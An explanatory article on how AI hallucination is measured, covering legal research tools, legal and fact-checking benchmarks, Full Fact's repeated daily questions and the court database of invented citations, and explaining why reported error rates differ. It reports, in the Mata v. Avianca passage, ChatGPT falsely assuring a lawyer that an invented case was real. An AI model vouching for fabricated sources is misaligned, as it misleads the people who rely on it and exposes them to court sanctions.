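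The advertising may have been true in a narrow sense, because a tool that links every citation to a document in its database can avoid citing cases that do not exist. It can still misstate what a case decided, cite a ruling that a higher court has overturned, or apply the law of the wrong jurisdiction. In HalluHard's results for research questions, search similarly removed most invented references but left many real ones that did not support the claim.

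Magesh and colleagues deliberately made many of their questions difficult. Some rested on a false premise, and others concerned recent changes in the law. The rates therefore reflect performance on a demanding test rather than in ordinary legal work, and the products have changed since 2024.

The scoring of a newer test reflects how much harm a single error can do in legal work. Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of 120 private legal tasks, based on one by the legal software company Harvey, in which models read case documents and write memos and other papers. One language model lists possible hallucinations in the result, and a second tries to dismiss each one. If a material error remains, the whole task scores zero. The check covers only agreement with the case documents, not whether citations to statutes and precedents are correct, which was the main subject of the Stanford study.

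### Answers from one day to the next

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has asked leading chatbots the same questions every day and scored the replies for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes political balance. Repeating the questions can reveal changes in a chatbot's answers that a single round would miss. In an earlier trial in 2026, chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims, according to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*.

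Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results, which cover ten weeks and 22 questions on topics ranging from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the replies by hand. The results were mixed. The chatbots were reliable on many questions, and none repeated the central misinformation around the more sensitive topics.

Full Fact found that chatbots repeatedly presented old figures or policies as current, and gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. Answers also changed over time, but Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases. In one, a chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer.

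The study repeated its 22 questions daily, which makes it strong evidence about consistency but weak evidence about overall accuracy. Seventy answers to one question show how much a chatbot varies on that question, but they cover only one topic. With so few questions, replacing two or three could change the general impression.

Even occasional variation in a chatbot's answers matters to someone who relies on it regularly. If a chatbot has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly each day, independently of other days, it has only a 59% chance of being right five days in a row. A user who asks only once cannot tell whether that day's answer is correct.

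### Invented citations in court

Court records document cases in which people acted on a model's errors. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The legal scholar Damien Charlotin maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI. It had several hundred entries by late 2025. Most involve false citations, from lawyers as well as from people who represent themselves.

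The count of these cases can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody records how many filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI. The database also misses every fabrication that the other side and the judge overlooked, or that a judge noticed but did not mention in a decision.

The number of recorded cases can rise while errors fall. Suppose that in one year 1,000 filings contain invented citations and courts expose 10% of them, which adds 100 cases to the database. The next year only 800 filings contain them, but judges now look for the problem and expose 30%. The database would gain 240 cases, more than twice as many as the year before, although the number of filings with invented citations fell by a fifth. The record does establish that invented citations keep getting past the people responsible for checking them.

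### Why the findings differ

Equally capable systems could have an error rate of 4% in one test and 45% in another, partly because tests calculate the rate differently. Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate of 17% is a share of all questions. Artificial Analysis excludes correctly answered questions from the total, so the same results would give a rate of about 49% by its definition. Argon's 15%, which uses that definition, would be 7% as a share of all questions. The broadcasters' 45% counts any significant fault, so their 20% for accuracy is closer to an ordinary error rate.

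Length also has a large effect on how often a text contains an error. A short factual question calls for one claim, and a model can decline to answer if its confidence is low. Declining is rarely useful when the task is a news summary or a legal memo, which contains dozens of claims. If each claim independently had a 99% chance of being right, a text with 50 claims would contain at least one error about 40% of the time. Halving the error rate per claim would lower this only to about 22%.

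Current events cause a different kind of failure, because a model's information ends with its training data. Argon appeared in the autumn of 2026, but its training data stop in March of that year, so without a search it has no information about a law that changed in the summer. It may also fail to detect the gap, because the old answer was correct throughout its training data. More knowledge of settled facts does not solve this, and search solves it only if the system finds the newer source and follows it.

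Specialised questions are also difficult because rules have exceptions. The chatbots Full Fact tested often stated a rule correctly for one nation but not for another, and a legal answer can be correct in one state and wrong in another. Such answers are plausible and cite real sources, so the model is less likely to flag them as uncertain and readers are less likely to doubt them.

The tests also change. Benchmark designers remove questions that models have mastered, as Artificial Analysis did in October 2026, and write harder ones. A rate can therefore stay at 30% over several generations of a benchmark even while models improve steadily on any fixed set of questions.

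Finally, the audits are mostly older than the comparisons. The legal study tested products from 2024 and the broadcasters tested products from mid-2025, before the models in the latest AA-Omniscience table existed. Some of the faults they found have probably become rarer, but Full Fact's results from 2026 suggest that outdated answers and missing exceptions persist.
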